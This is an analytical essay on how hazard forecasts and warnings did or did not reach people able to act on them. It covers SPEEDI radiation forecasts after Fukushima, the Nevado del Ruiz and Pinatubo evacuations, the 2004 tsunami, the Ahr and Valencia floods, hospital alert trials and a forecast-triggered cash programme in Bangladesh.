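The layout of the prime minister's office made things worse. Under the emergency manual, a crisis centre in the basement was supposed to gather information from every ministry. But a small group made the important decisions on a mezzanine and the fifth floor, and the head of the crisis centre was too busy with the earthquake and tsunami to attend regularly. Nobody invited the education ministry's leading officials, so no one in the group was responsible for SPEEDI, and no one mentioned it.

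Prime Minister Naoto Kan didn't understand SPEEDI well enough to ask for its radiation forecasts. He had led a nuclear drill that used the system only the year before, yet he told parliament in June 2011, "I had no idea what sort of information was available." He had evidently gone through the drill's procedures without learning what the maps were for.

Responsibility became even less clear on 16 March. At a meeting that day, the chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, told the education ministry to publish radiation measurements and the Nuclear Safety Commission to evaluate them. Nobody at the meeting mentioned SPEEDI. The ministry's leaders decided that the commission should now run the system and publish its forecasts, and sent over two operators. The commission accepted the operators but didn't think it had taken over the system, so for a week each body could regard publishing the forecasts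 as the other's job.

Some Japanese people suspected a cover-up. The ministry's report on its own conduct, dated 27 July 2012, couldn't establish whether officials had ever discussed releasing the forecasts to help people evacuate. The Japan Times editorial *SPEEDI report deepens suspicions* (2012) said nobody could be blamed for suspecting concealment. E-mails in *3/20 11:00 SPEEDI Data* (2011), from the files of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, show that the US embassy in Tokyo was passing on SPEEDI data by 20 March, three days before the Japanese public saw any.

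In April the agencies planned to withhold runs based on various assumed releases, arguing that they would confuse people. Edano overruled them on 25 April and ordered the release of everything. But reluctance to publish doesn't explain why officials also failed to show the maps to the prime minister. The committee's explanation is that officials thought the maps were useless for evacuation, which accounts for both the reluctance to publish and the failure to show him the maps.

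This counts against Betts's view that leaders' psychology, rather than the flow of information, causes most warning failures. The leaders had no forecast to dismiss in the first days at Fukushima. Some might well have dismissed one, since Haruki Madarame, who headed the Nuclear Safety Commission and was advising the ministers, later called the data no better than "a mere weather report". He was right that the data lacked doses, but a forecast of the plume's path would still have helped a family choose between three roads.

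A SPEEDI result did influence the government's response once it finally reached the prime minister. On 23 March the commission used measured radiation to work backwards to the size of the release, and estimated high thyroid doses for infants in places outside the evacuation zone. It took the estimate to the prime minister's office. A meeting chaired by Kan decided against widening the zone at once because the estimate assumed that a child stayed outdoors all day. The meeting called instead for measurements of children's thyroids, which began three days later.

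### What the inquiries meant by using the forecasts

The inquiries appear to disagree about whether the forecasts were useful for the evacuation. Chino reports that the Japanese government's Investigation Committee, the private Independent Investigation Commission, and the government's report to the International Atomic Energy Agency all concluded that officials should have actively used SPEEDI for the evacuation. The commission appointed by Japan's parliament, the Diet, concluded that the forecasts were of limited use for evacuation decisions and that Japan should strengthen emergency monitoring instead.

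Both findings can be true, because the two inquiries were largely answering different questions. The Investigation Committee wrote that if the government had distributed the maps, local governments and residents could have chosen a better time or direction in which to leave. A map with an assumed release can support that kind of comparison between routes and departure times. The Diet's commission was judging the forecasts as a basis for evacuation decisions, and whether to evacuate a town at all depends on the dose, which nobody could calculate.

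Some of the disagreement is real, however. Choosing a direction also depends on when the release happens, and the Investigation Committee made this look easier than it was. Its reconstruction joins hourly runs into a continuous forecast, but until 16 March each run covered only the next two hours. The latest hourly map at 11:00 on 15 March therefore didn't show the evening's wind. An official would have needed the longer forecasts, which had reached the off-site centre and NISA before dawn and at 06:51.

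The forecasts were also imperfect. Chino compared them with readings from monitoring posts that Fukushima Prefecture published in September 2012. On 12 and 15 March, the predicted plumes went roughly where the real ones did, but often one to three hours late. On the nearly windless mornings of 12 and 13 March, the system couldn't predict the small increases around the plant. Chino has an interest in a good result because he works for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which helped design SPEEDI. But he reports the misses, and anyone can check his comparison against the published readings.

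Advice to leave at three o'clock instead of four would be useless if it came two hours late, but the same delay matters much less when the wind is forecast to blow towards the north-west for thirteen hours, as it was on 15 March.

### How much better links could have helped

None of the people who received the forecast maps had a duty to take them to those choosing the evacuation zones. There was also no threshold at which the maps would trigger an evacuation, and nobody could have set the usual dose threshold because the maps did not show real doses. A rule could have used the plume's direction instead. For example, it could have barred towns from sending people along any road forecast to be under the plume in the next six hours if there was another way out.

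The local headquarters also never formally received the authority it was meant to have. Under the emergency plan, the prime minister was supposed to delegate part of his power to this headquarters, which was in the off-site centre, had SPEEDI and was close to the towns. NISA staff took the delegation document to his office on 11 March but missed the chance to get it approved, and they never completed it despite repeated inquiries. The local headquarters acted as though it had the power. By 15 March its staff were abandoning the centre, and they moved to the prefectural office that day.

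Better links to the prime minister would probably have changed little before 15 March. The 3 km and 10 km evacuation zones made sense whatever the wind direction, and the plume mostly blew out to sea between the evening of 12 March and the evening of 14 March. With a forecast, officials might have moved the people at Karino sooner or sent them somewhere other than Tsushima.

On 15 March a link to the mayors could have done much more. The government's order to stay indoors was already right, so the prime minister had nothing to correct. Namie and Minamisoma were organising the journeys, and Minamisoma's mayor, Katsunobu Sakurai, says his city received nothing for more than a week. NISA had its map of the north-west about eight hours before people set out at 15:00. Nobody needed release data to phone the mayors and advise them to keep residents inside until the wind changed, or to send them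 another way.

The Investigation Committee suggests that residents could have left after 07:00 on 16 March, when the forecast plume was heading for the sea. By noon it had swung back over land to the south-west, just as readings at the plant's gate passed 10,000 microsieverts an hour again. That left about five hours to leave safely, and towns would have needed buses ready and a fresh forecast every hour to use them.

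### The regulator's ban

The government dissolved NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission after the accident and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in September 2012. In March 2016, the NRA ruled out using SPEEDI or any similar real-time forecast for emergency decisions. The NRA argued that it is "impossible to predict the timing of the release", so no such simulation can be reliable, and that acting on one might increase people's exposure by causing panic (quoted in Juraku and Sugawara, 2019, *Structural Ignorance in Nuclear Safety and Emergency Preparedness Controversies*).

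Under the new approach, officials evacuate people near a plant when conditions inside it reach set criteria, before any release. Further out, they act on measured radiation. In principle, this ties decisions to evidence much more tightly than the old approach did, because the thresholds are fixed in advance and nobody has to interpret a map.

An evacuation rule tied to the state of the reactors would have helped the people closest to Fukushima Daiichi. The plant met the legal definition of a nuclear emergency at about 15:36 on 11 March. At 17:42, NISA and the industry minister asked Kan to declare one, but he had questions about the reactors and the law that the officials couldn't answer, and then he left for a meeting of party leaders. He declared the emergency at 19:03, and the first national evacuation order followed at 21:23. The rule could have saved most of those nearly six hours. Radiation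 at the plant's boundary didn't start to rise until about 04:00 the next morning, so there was time to move people before the release.

The new approach would have been less help to the families who left Namie and Minamisoma on 15 March. The reading of 330 microsieverts came that evening, after many of them had made the journey. Officials can use a measurement to tell people to leave a contaminated place, but not to warn them about contaminated air that hasn't arrived yet. Urabe's chronology also reports that 23 of the prefecture's 24 monitoring posts were out of action after the earthquake and tsunami, and that systematic emergency monitoring didn't start until 15 March.

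Measurements and information about plant conditions, like forecasts, can fail to reach the people who need them. American aircraft mapped the contamination from 17 to 20 March, and the results went to NISA and the education ministry. The Nuclear Safety Commission, whose job was to evaluate such data, didn't have them until the ministry asked for them to be sent on. On 12 March ministers ordered an evacuation around a second plant, Fukushima Daini, because a building at Daiichi had exploded. The reactors at Daini were fairly stable and had plenty of water, but that information played no part in the discussion. The nearby town of Hirono urged all its residents to leave.

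The NRA's point about timing is a good reason not to let a forecast override a precautionary circle near the plant, but it is a weak argument for banning forecasts altogether. It doesn't apply when the wind is steady, and without forecasts people must pick a road with no information about the plume. The argument about panic is even weaker, because many residents left on 15 March despite an order to stay indoors, without having seen any forecast.

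A fuller version of the argument, *Structural Ignorance of Expertise in Nuclear Safety Controversies* (2021), criticises how the NRA reached its decision. The NRA's policy document cited none of the accident inquiries, and the agency held no public deliberation. The paper accepts that nobody can predict when a damaged reactor will fail, and it opposes letting SPEEDI make decisions automatically. It proposes that experts use the system to explain to decision-makers how different scenarios could turn out, under arrangements made before an accident. The researchers found that France, Canada and Sweden all plan for this kind of use, but did not assess how well prepared those countries are.

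The government also contradicted its own regulator. Five days before the NRA's statement, a council of ministers said that the national government shouldn't stop prefectures from consulting SPEEDI on their own initiative. But the NRA ended funding for the system, and prefectural offices no longer have the terminals. Many local officials say they couldn't use forecasts without national endorsement anyway, because they couldn't justify the decision to residents.

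On 26 September 2023, the Science Council of Japan called on the NRA to reverse its position on forecasts. It argued that measurements are more reliable than forecasts but may be missing early in an accident and can't show what is coming, so the two complement each other. It called the existing arrangement "abnormal" because the law makes the national government responsible for supporting local governments. It wanted a single set of guidelines stating how to use forecasts and who is responsible for protective measures. It also asked the NRA to arrange to get advice from meteorologists and other specialists during an emergency, and called for drills that involve residents.

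The opinion comes from a subcommittee of earth scientists, who could be expected to value forecasting, but the events of 15 March support its main claim. Its call to settle who is responsible is more useful than a better model would be, because the model was good enough that day. The council's four proposals don't specify how steady the predicted wind must be before a town changes its evacuation route, who telephones the mayor, or what the mayor should do if nobody calls.

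## How eruption, tsunami and flood forecasts reached or missed those who could order evacuation

In 2011 the mayors near Fukushima lacked SPEEDI's forecasts, which government offices already had. In Colombia in 1985, by contrast, scientists had published a map that showed mud from a nearby volcano covering the whole town of Armero, and local civil defence offices had put up copies. About five weeks after the first version of the map appeared, mud from the volcano killed most of the town's residents.

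Six years later, scientists at Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines linked a numbered alert scale to evacuation zones, and tens of thousands of people left before the eruption. These two cases are the best to compare because in both, scientists identified the danger weeks ahead but couldn't say when it would arrive. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 and the floods in Germany's Ahr valley in 2021 and around Valencia in 2024 left much less time.

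### Nevado del Ruiz and the evening of 13 November 1985

An eruption of Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano, can melt the ice and send mudflows called lahars down the river valleys. In 1845 a lahar killed 1,000 people and crossed the site where Armero later stood. Climbers began reporting earthquakes and plumes of gas in December 1984. The national geology institute, INGEOMINAS, finished a preliminary hazard map on 7 October 1985 and revised it in November. In its October report, the institute estimated a 100% chance of catastrophic lahars if the volcano erupted.

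Many people received this forecast. The National Research Council's *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, by a study team that visited Colombia after the disaster, describes briefings for national agencies, a census of people living along the rivers, and thousands of leaflets. Members of Colombia's Congress complained that the campaign might frighten the public, though the team found no evidence that it had. Officials in Armero thought the risk was lower than the scientists did. The civil defence volunteers who visited the towns didn't know in detail what a lahar could do, and the mayor of Armero reportedly imagined slow-moving mud that would give him plenty of time.

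At about 15:00 on 13 November, a steam explosion threw up a column of ash. The regional director of Civil Defense learned of it within about an hour, and INGEOMINAS's regional director advised him to prepare evacuations. An emergency committee met at 17:00 in Ibagué, the state capital. It named Armero among the towns that should get ready and asked the police to alert their stations. The Red Cross also told the committee that conditions in the north of the state were back to normal.

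At about 19:30, at least three and a half hours before the mud arrived, the Red Cross in Ibagué reportedly radioed its Armero office to order an evacuation, which local officials were to carry out. The National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991) found no reports of a systematic effort to warn large numbers of residents. Radio announcers had told listeners to stay calm and indoors, and a priest had reassured his congregation at the six o'clock mass.

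The main eruption began just after 21:00. At about 21:45 officials in another town told the regional director, who tried to radio an evacuation order to Armero but couldn't get through. At about 22:30 he overheard other people warning Armero by radio that an "avalanche" was coming. The mudflow reached the town some time after 23:00. It reportedly swept the mayor away while he was telling someone over his ham radio that he didn't see much danger. An estimated 22,000 people died in Armero. Many of them could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour. Another mudflow killed as many as 1,800 people near Chinchiná, on the other side of the volcano, according to the National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991).

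The forecast reached people, and the regional director acted like someone with the power to order an evacuation. Armero had no threshold, such as ash falling on the town, at which local officials had to move people whether or not they were convinced of the danger. It also had no default for when nobody could reach the town by radio. Officials had scheduled a meeting for 15 November to discuss how to warn the public and what to tell people to do.

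The National Research Council's team couldn't verify every detail of this account, and many of the people who knew which messages arrived died that night. The 19:30 order is the most important detail and among the hardest to confirm. Either the Armero office never received it, which means communications failed much earlier than 21:45, or local officials had a clear instruction and didn't carry it out.

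Voight (1990), in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, calls the disaster a "calculated risk" because the government wasn't willing to bear the costs of an early evacuation or a false alarm. That fairly describes October, when officials knew the danger and left people where they were. It fits the last hours less well, because by then the regional director was trying to get everyone out.

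### Pinatubo's alert levels and evacuation zones

Pinatubo had been quiet for about 500 years, and many people who lived near it didn't believe it was a volcano. In August 1990 Aeta people from its slopes, led by a nun, Sister Emma Fondevilla, reported rumbling and cracks in the ground to PHIVOLCS, the national volcano institute. A PHIVOLCS team told local officials that it had found no sign of an approaching eruption. Sister Emma came back on 3 April 1991, the day after a series of steam explosions. This time PHIVOLCS recorded about 500 earthquakes on a portable instrument. Although it was still unsure whether the cause was volcanic, it recommended evacuating villages within 10 km, and about 5,000 Aetas moved into camps.

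Scientists from the US Geological Survey joined PHIVOLCS later that month. *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, by Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, is the scientists' own account of what followed. The scientists had no record of how earlier eruptions had built up, so they couldn't promise a prediction. On 13 May they introduced five alert levels, based on how much unrest they could detect. Civil defence officials and military commanders then wrote response plans loosely tied to the levels.

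The alert began at level 2, for unrest that probably involved magma. In June the levels and the evacuation zones rose together.

| Date in June 1991 | Alert level | Evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | 3: eruption possible within two weeks | About 10,000 Aetas moved to camps |
| 7 June | 4: eruption possible within 24 hours | Zambales province ordered people out to 20 km on the west side |
| 9 June | 5: eruption in progress | PHIVOLCS recommended 20 km on all sides; about 25,000 people had left by then |
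| 10 June | 5 | US commanders moved 14,500 people out of Clark Air Base |
| 14 June | 5 | PHIVOLCS widened the recommended zone to 30 km |
| 15 June | 5 | PHIVOLCS widened it to 40 km during the largest eruption |

Large explosions began on 12 June, five days after level 4, and the climax came three days after that.

Only the director of PHIVOLCS could set the alert level, which prevented scientists at different stations from announcing different ones, but he couldn't order anyone to leave. Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues explain in *People's Response to Eruption Warning* that disaster councils and local officials issued the evacuation orders, soon after PHIVOLCS declared each danger zone. Pinatubo stands where three provinces meet, two of the governorships were in dispute, and an election was approaching. A governor who received an alert level and a danger radius could still refuse to act,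 but he didn't have to work out what an increase in sulphur dioxide meant for a particular village.

The scientists also drew a hazard map, which they began distributing on 23 May, but PHIVOLCS recommended circular zones because officials could understand them easily and widen them quickly. A regional civil defence director had advised drawing a circle with a pencil on a string. The circles led some people to leave homes that were in little danger, so there was too little transport for others who were in real danger.

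Many volcanoes go quiet just before they erupt, so other rules required the scientists to wait a week after activity decreased before lowering the alert from level 4 to 3, and 72 hours before lowering it from 3 to 2.

The scientists also needed people to believe them, so they showed a video of volcanic hazards to everyone from the president to villagers. The film-maker Maurice Krafft had made it in response to the misunderstandings at Nevado del Ruiz. It included shocking footage of mudflows and hot ash. Viewers were often disbelieving at first, but the film slowly won over some sceptics.

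The eruption itself killed between 200 and 300 people. About 180 of them died when roofs collapsed under ash soaked by a typhoon, a danger the scientists had treated mostly as a nuisance. Punongbayan and colleagues estimate that more than 20,000 people escaped certain death, while the US Geological Survey has since estimated that more than 5,000 lives were saved. By either estimate, the evacuation succeeded, but the warnings did not reach many people in time. In the survey by Tayag and colleagues, 29% of 234 respondents learned of the danger only when they saw the first large explosions.

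The scientists were also lucky. They raised the alert to level 3 partly because of a false report of a new lava spine. They raised it to level 5 after observers mistook another kind of ground-hugging current from the volcano for a pyroclastic flow, an avalanche of hot ash and gas. They think the second mistake persuaded more people to flee. It also helped, they say, that the volcano went from unrest to eruption without a long pause that would have made them look foolish.

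### The Indian Ocean, the Ahr valley and Valencia

On 26 December 2004 an earthquake off Sumatra set off a tsunami that killed about 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean. About 15 minutes after the earthquake, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii issued a bulletin that correctly reported no threat to the Pacific, the region the Center served. About an hour after the earthquake, the Center raised its magnitude estimate and mentioned a possible tsunami near the epicentre. It had almost no sea-level readings from the Indian Ocean to confirm one, and no arrangement for warning most of the countries there.

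The waves took roughly two hours to reach Sri Lanka and Thailand and about seven to reach Somalia. National and local authorities could have cleared beaches in that time, but most had no official warning and gave no order before the first wave. The warning chain lacked a named recipient in each country. The people nearest the earthquake, in northern Sumatra, had less than half an hour, so a message routed through Hawaii and a national capital would probably have reached them too late. They needed to know to run uphill after a long, violent earthquake near the coast, without waiting for a warning.

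In the Ahr valley, by contrast, officials had forecasts and a recognised person in charge. The European Flood Awareness System began notifying German authorities of flood danger in the Rhine basin, which includes the Ahr, about four days before the flood of 14 July 2021. On the afternoon of the 14th, the state environment agency forecast a river level of more than 5 metres at Altenahr, far above the previous record of about 3.7 metres. Early that evening it lowered the forecast to about 4 metres, then raised it again.

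The district head was responsible for disaster control. The district didn't order people within 50 metres of the river to leave until after 23:00, when the flood had already destroyed houses upstream. About 135 people died in the valley. Prosecutors closed their criminal investigation of the district head in 2024 because they couldn't prove that an earlier order would have saved particular victims. That is a demanding standard, so their decision doesn't show that an earlier order would have been useless. The valley had no rule requiring evacuation by a given time when a forecast exceeded a given level.

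Spain's weather agency issued a red warning for the Valencia area at about 07:30 on 29 October 2024. The regional government, which was in charge of the emergency response, convened its crisis committee at 17:00 and sent an alert to mobile phones at 20:11, after water had flooded several towns. The alert told people to avoid travelling, which was poor advice for anyone on a ground floor or in an underground car park. About 230 people died in the province.

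Responsibility for the delay is disputed. Regional officials argued that national agencies hadn't told them clearly enough about the rising water in the Poyo ravine, the channel behind much of the destruction. The national government replied that the region had ample warning and the power to act. A judge in Catarroja opened a criminal investigation of two former regional emergency officials. In interim rulings, she described the alert as late, but at the end of 2025 no court had convicted anyone. Whichever account is right, the region had no deadline for warning the public once a red warning was in force.

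### Where each warning stopped

| Disaster | Forecast and lead time | Who received it | Who could order evacuation | When the order came | Deaths | Missing part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevado del Ruiz, 1985 | Map of mudflow zones, 5 weeks; eruption report, over an hour | National, regional and local officials | Regional and local officials | Reportedly 19:30, but nobody carried it out | About 22,000 in Armero | Threshold and default action |
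| Pinatubo, 1991 | Alert level 4, 5 days before large explosions | Civil defence, provinces, military bases | Disaster councils, local officials, base commanders | From 7 June for the 20 km zone | 200 to 300 in the eruption | None that stopped the evacuation |
| Indian Ocean, 2004 | Earthquake bulletin, about 2 hours before waves reached Sri Lanka | Mainly Pacific countries | National and local authorities | Mostly never | About 230,000 | Named recipient |
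| Ahr valley, 2021 | Regional flood notices, 4 days; river forecast, several hours | State and district officials | District head | After 23:00 | About 135 | Threshold and deadline |
| Valencia, 2024 | Red rain warning, about half a day | Regional government and the public | Regional government | Phone alert at 20:11, advising against travel | About 230 | Deadline (responsibility contested) |

The forecast failed to reach the authorities at all only in the Indian Ocean. In the other three failures, officials had the information but still had to decide, during the emergency, how bad it was and what to tell people. This was slow, and each extra hour looked reasonable because the next report might be reassuring. Ibagué's committee heard that the ashfall had ended, and the Ahr forecast dropped for a while. Pinatubo's rule against lowering the alert quickly directly addressed this problem. A similar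 rule in the Ahr valley would have kept officials preparing for 5 metres through the early evening.

Officials at Pinatubo had mostly worked out in advance how to respond to each alert level. By late May they knew that level 3 meant urgent preparation and that level 4 meant people near the volcano had to leave. They still had discretion, so the arrangement was less binding than an automatic order or an aid programme that releases money when a forecast crosses a fixed threshold. It worked because each new level gave everyone a reason to act that day.

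One successful evacuation can't prove that the numbered scale was responsible. At Pinatubo, ten weeks passed between the April explosions and the climactic eruption, and the scientists had helicopters, a stock of monitoring equipment and the example of Armero. A scale would have been less useful in a valley that floods within hours, unless officials had already agreed on the evacuation zones. But lack of time can't explain why Armero ended so differently from Pinatubo. Counting from the first reports of unrest, Armero had even more time, and its hazard map came out earlier relative to the eruption.

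### Were the warnings as clear as they look now?

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once its outcome is known. Inquiries are prone to it because they work backwards from the disaster, collecting the signs that pointed to it and passing over those that didn't. A fair inquiry judges officials by what they could have concluded from what they knew at the time, including the chance that an evacuation would prove unnecessary.

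The objection has some force for the weeks before Nevado del Ruiz erupted. INGEOMINAS pointed out that earthquakes like those it was recording had accompanied large eruptions only about 25% of the time. A small eruption on 11 September had hurt nobody. On 12 November geologists climbed to the summit and saw no clear sign of an imminent explosion. Similar unrest at volcanoes in Papua New Guinea, the United States and Italy had gone on for years without an eruption, so an evacuation in October could have kept people from their homes and work indefinitely.

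That argument has much less force for the last evening. If the 25% chance was spread evenly over 100 nights (an assumption made for illustration), the chance on any one night was 1 in 400. With 22,000 lives at risk, each night at home carried an expected loss of 55 lives. Moving people to higher ground for one night would have avoided that loss, even before accounting for the explosion and the falling ash. Officials could have estimated the loss at the time, because they had a map of the expected mudflow and a count of the people in its path. By 21:45 they no longer needed to estimate a probability, because the volcano had erupted and INGEOMINAS had said that an eruption would certainly cause lahars.

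In the officials' favour, the National Research Council doubts that people would have left their homes in darkness and heavy rain, for a vague reason, before anyone had seen a mudflow. But this supports warning them earlier, in the afternoon, more than it supports giving no warning.

The false alarm that officials had feared came three days after the disaster. The Los Angeles Times' *False Alarm Spurs Fear of New Eruption* reports that Colombia's communications minister mistakenly announced on national radio and television that the volcano had erupted again, and told people along the rivers to leave. After 22,000 deaths, officials evidently considered a needless evacuation a smaller risk than they had on the day of the eruption.

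The people who were right about Pinatubo also look better in hindsight than they did at the time. On the eve of the eruption, the mayor of Angeles City, next to Clark Air Base, said the Americans were overreacting and causing panic. If Pinatubo had gone quiet that week, many people would have agreed with him. One military commander mistakenly thought level 4 meant he had 24 hours to evacuate, and when 24 hours passed without an explosion, journalists complained that the prediction was wrong. The scientists weren't confident until 6 June that an eruption was coming soon.

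Evacuation can also kill people. Rappler cites PHIVOLCS figures of 717 deaths from the 1991 disaster, including 353 from disease in evacuation centres. By the scientists' count, the eruption directly killed fewer people than disease did. If all 353 deaths resulted from evacuating and the evacuation saved 5,000 people, the cost-loss rule, counting only lives, favours evacuation when the chance of a large eruption is above about 7%. If it saved 20,000, the threshold is below 2%. Both thresholds are probably too high, because after a false alarm people could have gone home within a quiet fortnight, whereas the real eruption left many with no village to return to. On 10 June the scientists judged the probability of a large explosive eruption to be "high", so the decision to evacuate was sound whether or not the volcano then erupted.

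After the eruption had proved them right, Punongbayan and colleagues wrote that they should have worried less about overstating the hazard and more about speeding up the evacuation. A year later, in July 1992, a new lava dome began to grow in the crater. This counted as an eruption under the wording of their scale, and PHIVOLCS kept the alert at level 5 for nearly five months. Residents could see nothing happening, and the scientists think the long alert probably lost them some of the trust they had earned. In December they rewrote the scale so that level 5 applied only to large explosive eruptions.

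## Trials and records of measurements that trigger action in medicine, aid and banking

Researchers can't test whether Pinatubo's alert scale would have changed the outcome at Armero on 13 November 1985. But hospitals, aid agencies and bank regulators deal with many cases that resemble one another, so researchers can compare people who got a warning, or an action tied to one, with people who didn't. The evidence ranges from a randomised trial of hospital alerts to the record of a rule that US regulators applied to hundreds of banks.

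### Kidney alerts that required no response

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. About 15% of hospital patients get it, usually without symptoms, and doctors record it in fewer than half of cases. Software can detect it from routine blood tests because creatinine, a waste product, builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether alerting doctors to the condition helps patients.

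Over 22 months, software at six American hospitals randomly assigned 6,030 adults with kidney injury to two groups. For 3,059, a pop-up appeared whenever someone authorized to write orders opened the patient's record. For the other 2,971, the software logged an alert that nobody saw. The pop-up linked to a set of low-risk tests and had an option to add the diagnosis to the patient's problem list. Clinicians could silence it for 48 hours by agreeing or disagreeing with the diagnosis. They didn't have to respond further, and their training before the trial didn't recommend any treatment.

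| Outcome | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Kidney injury on the patient's problem list | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Order for intravenous fluids within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Death within 14 days, at the two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% |

The alerts improved the records but not the patients' health. Before the trial, the researchers decided that a 20% relative reduction in bad outcomes would justify interrupting doctors. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 7% reduction to a 13% increase, which rules out a benefit that large. The trial may have understated the effect somewhat, because the same clinicians treated both groups and could have learned from the alerts to spot kidney injury in patients who had no alerts.

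At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with alerts died, compared with 33 of 386 without. At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with alerts, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had planned to look at each hospital separately, and grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. There are 31 ways to divide six hospitals into two groups. The difference between the two kinds of hospital had a P value of 0.001, so even testing all 31 groupings would have had at most about a 3% chance of producing a gap in deaths this large by luck. The researchers also examined other outcomes, which makes a lucky finding more likely. The result is strong enough to worry a hospital that uses such alerts, but another trial would have to confirm it.

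Nobody knows how the alerts could have caused deaths. Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021) quotes Wilson asking whether clinicians gave too much fluid or got distracted, and concluding that there was no "clear culprit". Dialysis and worsening kidney injury didn't account for the difference in deaths, which makes kidney treatment a less likely cause.

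The ethics boards had let the researchers enrol patients without their consent, partly because the alert seemed unlikely to affect anyone's welfare. In decision theory, a test that takes no time or effort can't hurt someone who understands it and may ignore it. These alerts could interrupt busy doctors, however, and the system generated about 38 per patient, counting the silent ones. A doctor may also fully understand an alert and still not know what to do about it.

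Later studies found somewhat more benefit. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies of 41,837 patients and found that alerts were associated with less worsening of kidney injury but not with fewer deaths. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that seven of ten non-randomised studies found better outcomes for patients, whereas the three earlier randomised trials were less favourable and raised the possibility of harm. A hospital that compares its patients before and after installing an alert may credit the software with improvements that would have happened anyway.

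*EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) describes another trial that Wilson presented, which tested an alert with a specific purpose in more than 5,000 patients who had kidney injury and were taking a drug that could make it worse. Clinicians who got the alert were significantly more likely to stop the drug. This suggests that an alert changes treatment more when there is an obvious response. The evidence that the alert helped patients is weaker, because outcomes improved only in a subgroup.

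### How often clinicians override alerts

Hospital software also warns doctors when they prescribe drugs that can interact dangerously. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites override rates of 49% to 96% for these alerts across health systems, with a median of 87%. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that doctors at one Saudi hospital overrode 92% of alerts in 2020 (6,551 of 7,098).

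The reasons doctors gave for overriding warnings suggest that they ignored fewer of them than those figures imply. In the Saudi hospital, doctors said they would monitor the patient as recommended in 33% of overrides, and adjust the dose as recommended in another 27%. If they did so, they followed the advice in about 60% of the cases that the software counted as overrides. However, some may have picked whichever reason closed the alert fastest.

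Clinicians are also right to override many alerts. The 2025 review describes a medical centre whose staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which reviewers later judged clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and brought back a version with 75% fewer alerts, which clinicians accepted more readily.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can make overriding alerts a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss those that could prevent harm. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites research in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert in a visit. If acceptance kept falling at that rate, a doctor who accepted half of all first alerts would accept only 12% of fifth alerts.

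Clinicians override better-targeted alerts less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. Nearly all those overrides concerned patients who had taken such painkillers before. Among patients who hadn't, clinicians overrode 37 of 949 alerts, or 4%. They were probably overriding alerts because the patient had already tolerated the drug, which the alert didn't take into account. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports override rates between 22% and 29% in another Saudi sample, of 46,212 medication alerts.

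An override rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the alerts were right. A rate of 90% could mean that doctors are carelessly dismissing correct alerts or that the software is producing many wrong ones.

### Cash released by a flood forecast

In Bangladesh in 2020, the United Nations agreed what it would do if a flood forecast crossed a threshold. Before the flood season peaked, officials had chosen the river gauge, secured the money and planned how to pay people.

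The first stage of the rule required forecasts to show a more than 50% chance that the Jamuna River would exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second for three days in a row, a flow expected about once in five years. The forecast met this condition on 4 July, ten days ahead, and World Food Programme staff began phoning households to check their details. The second stage required a five-day forecast that the river would rise at least 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. The forecast met this condition on 11 July, which committed the programme to pay.

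It sent 4,500 taka (about $53, or two weeks' food) to each of 23,434 households. More than half got the money on 14 July, and on average the cash arrived seven days before the flood peaked locally. During the previous year's floods, the UN's emergency fund approved the money 35 days after the peak and households got it after about 100 days, according to *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021). Deciding in advance thus saved the weeks officials had spent on approval and the longer time staff had needed for delivery.

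The programme paid through only one mobile-money company, bKash, so households with a working bKash account got the cash and others on the same lists of poor families did not. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) used this accident to compare 6,803 households selected for payment with 2,235 that weren't, mostly through phone surveys 10 to 12 weeks later. The figures for households with the cash are the average for those without it plus the estimated effect.

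| Outcome | Without the cash | With the cash |
|---|---|---|
| Did something to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Evacuated livestock | 17% | 21% |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | 11% |

The last figure, though the most impressive, is the least reliable because it comes from a smaller survey that asked people in December to recall July. Adults' diets were clearly better at five months but not at three.

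The study wasn't randomised and had no data from before the flood. The households that received cash were slightly better educated, and people who keep a mobile-money account working may also be better organised in ways that help during a flood. But 12% of the comparison group said they had received the programme's cash. If they had, the measured effects would be too small.

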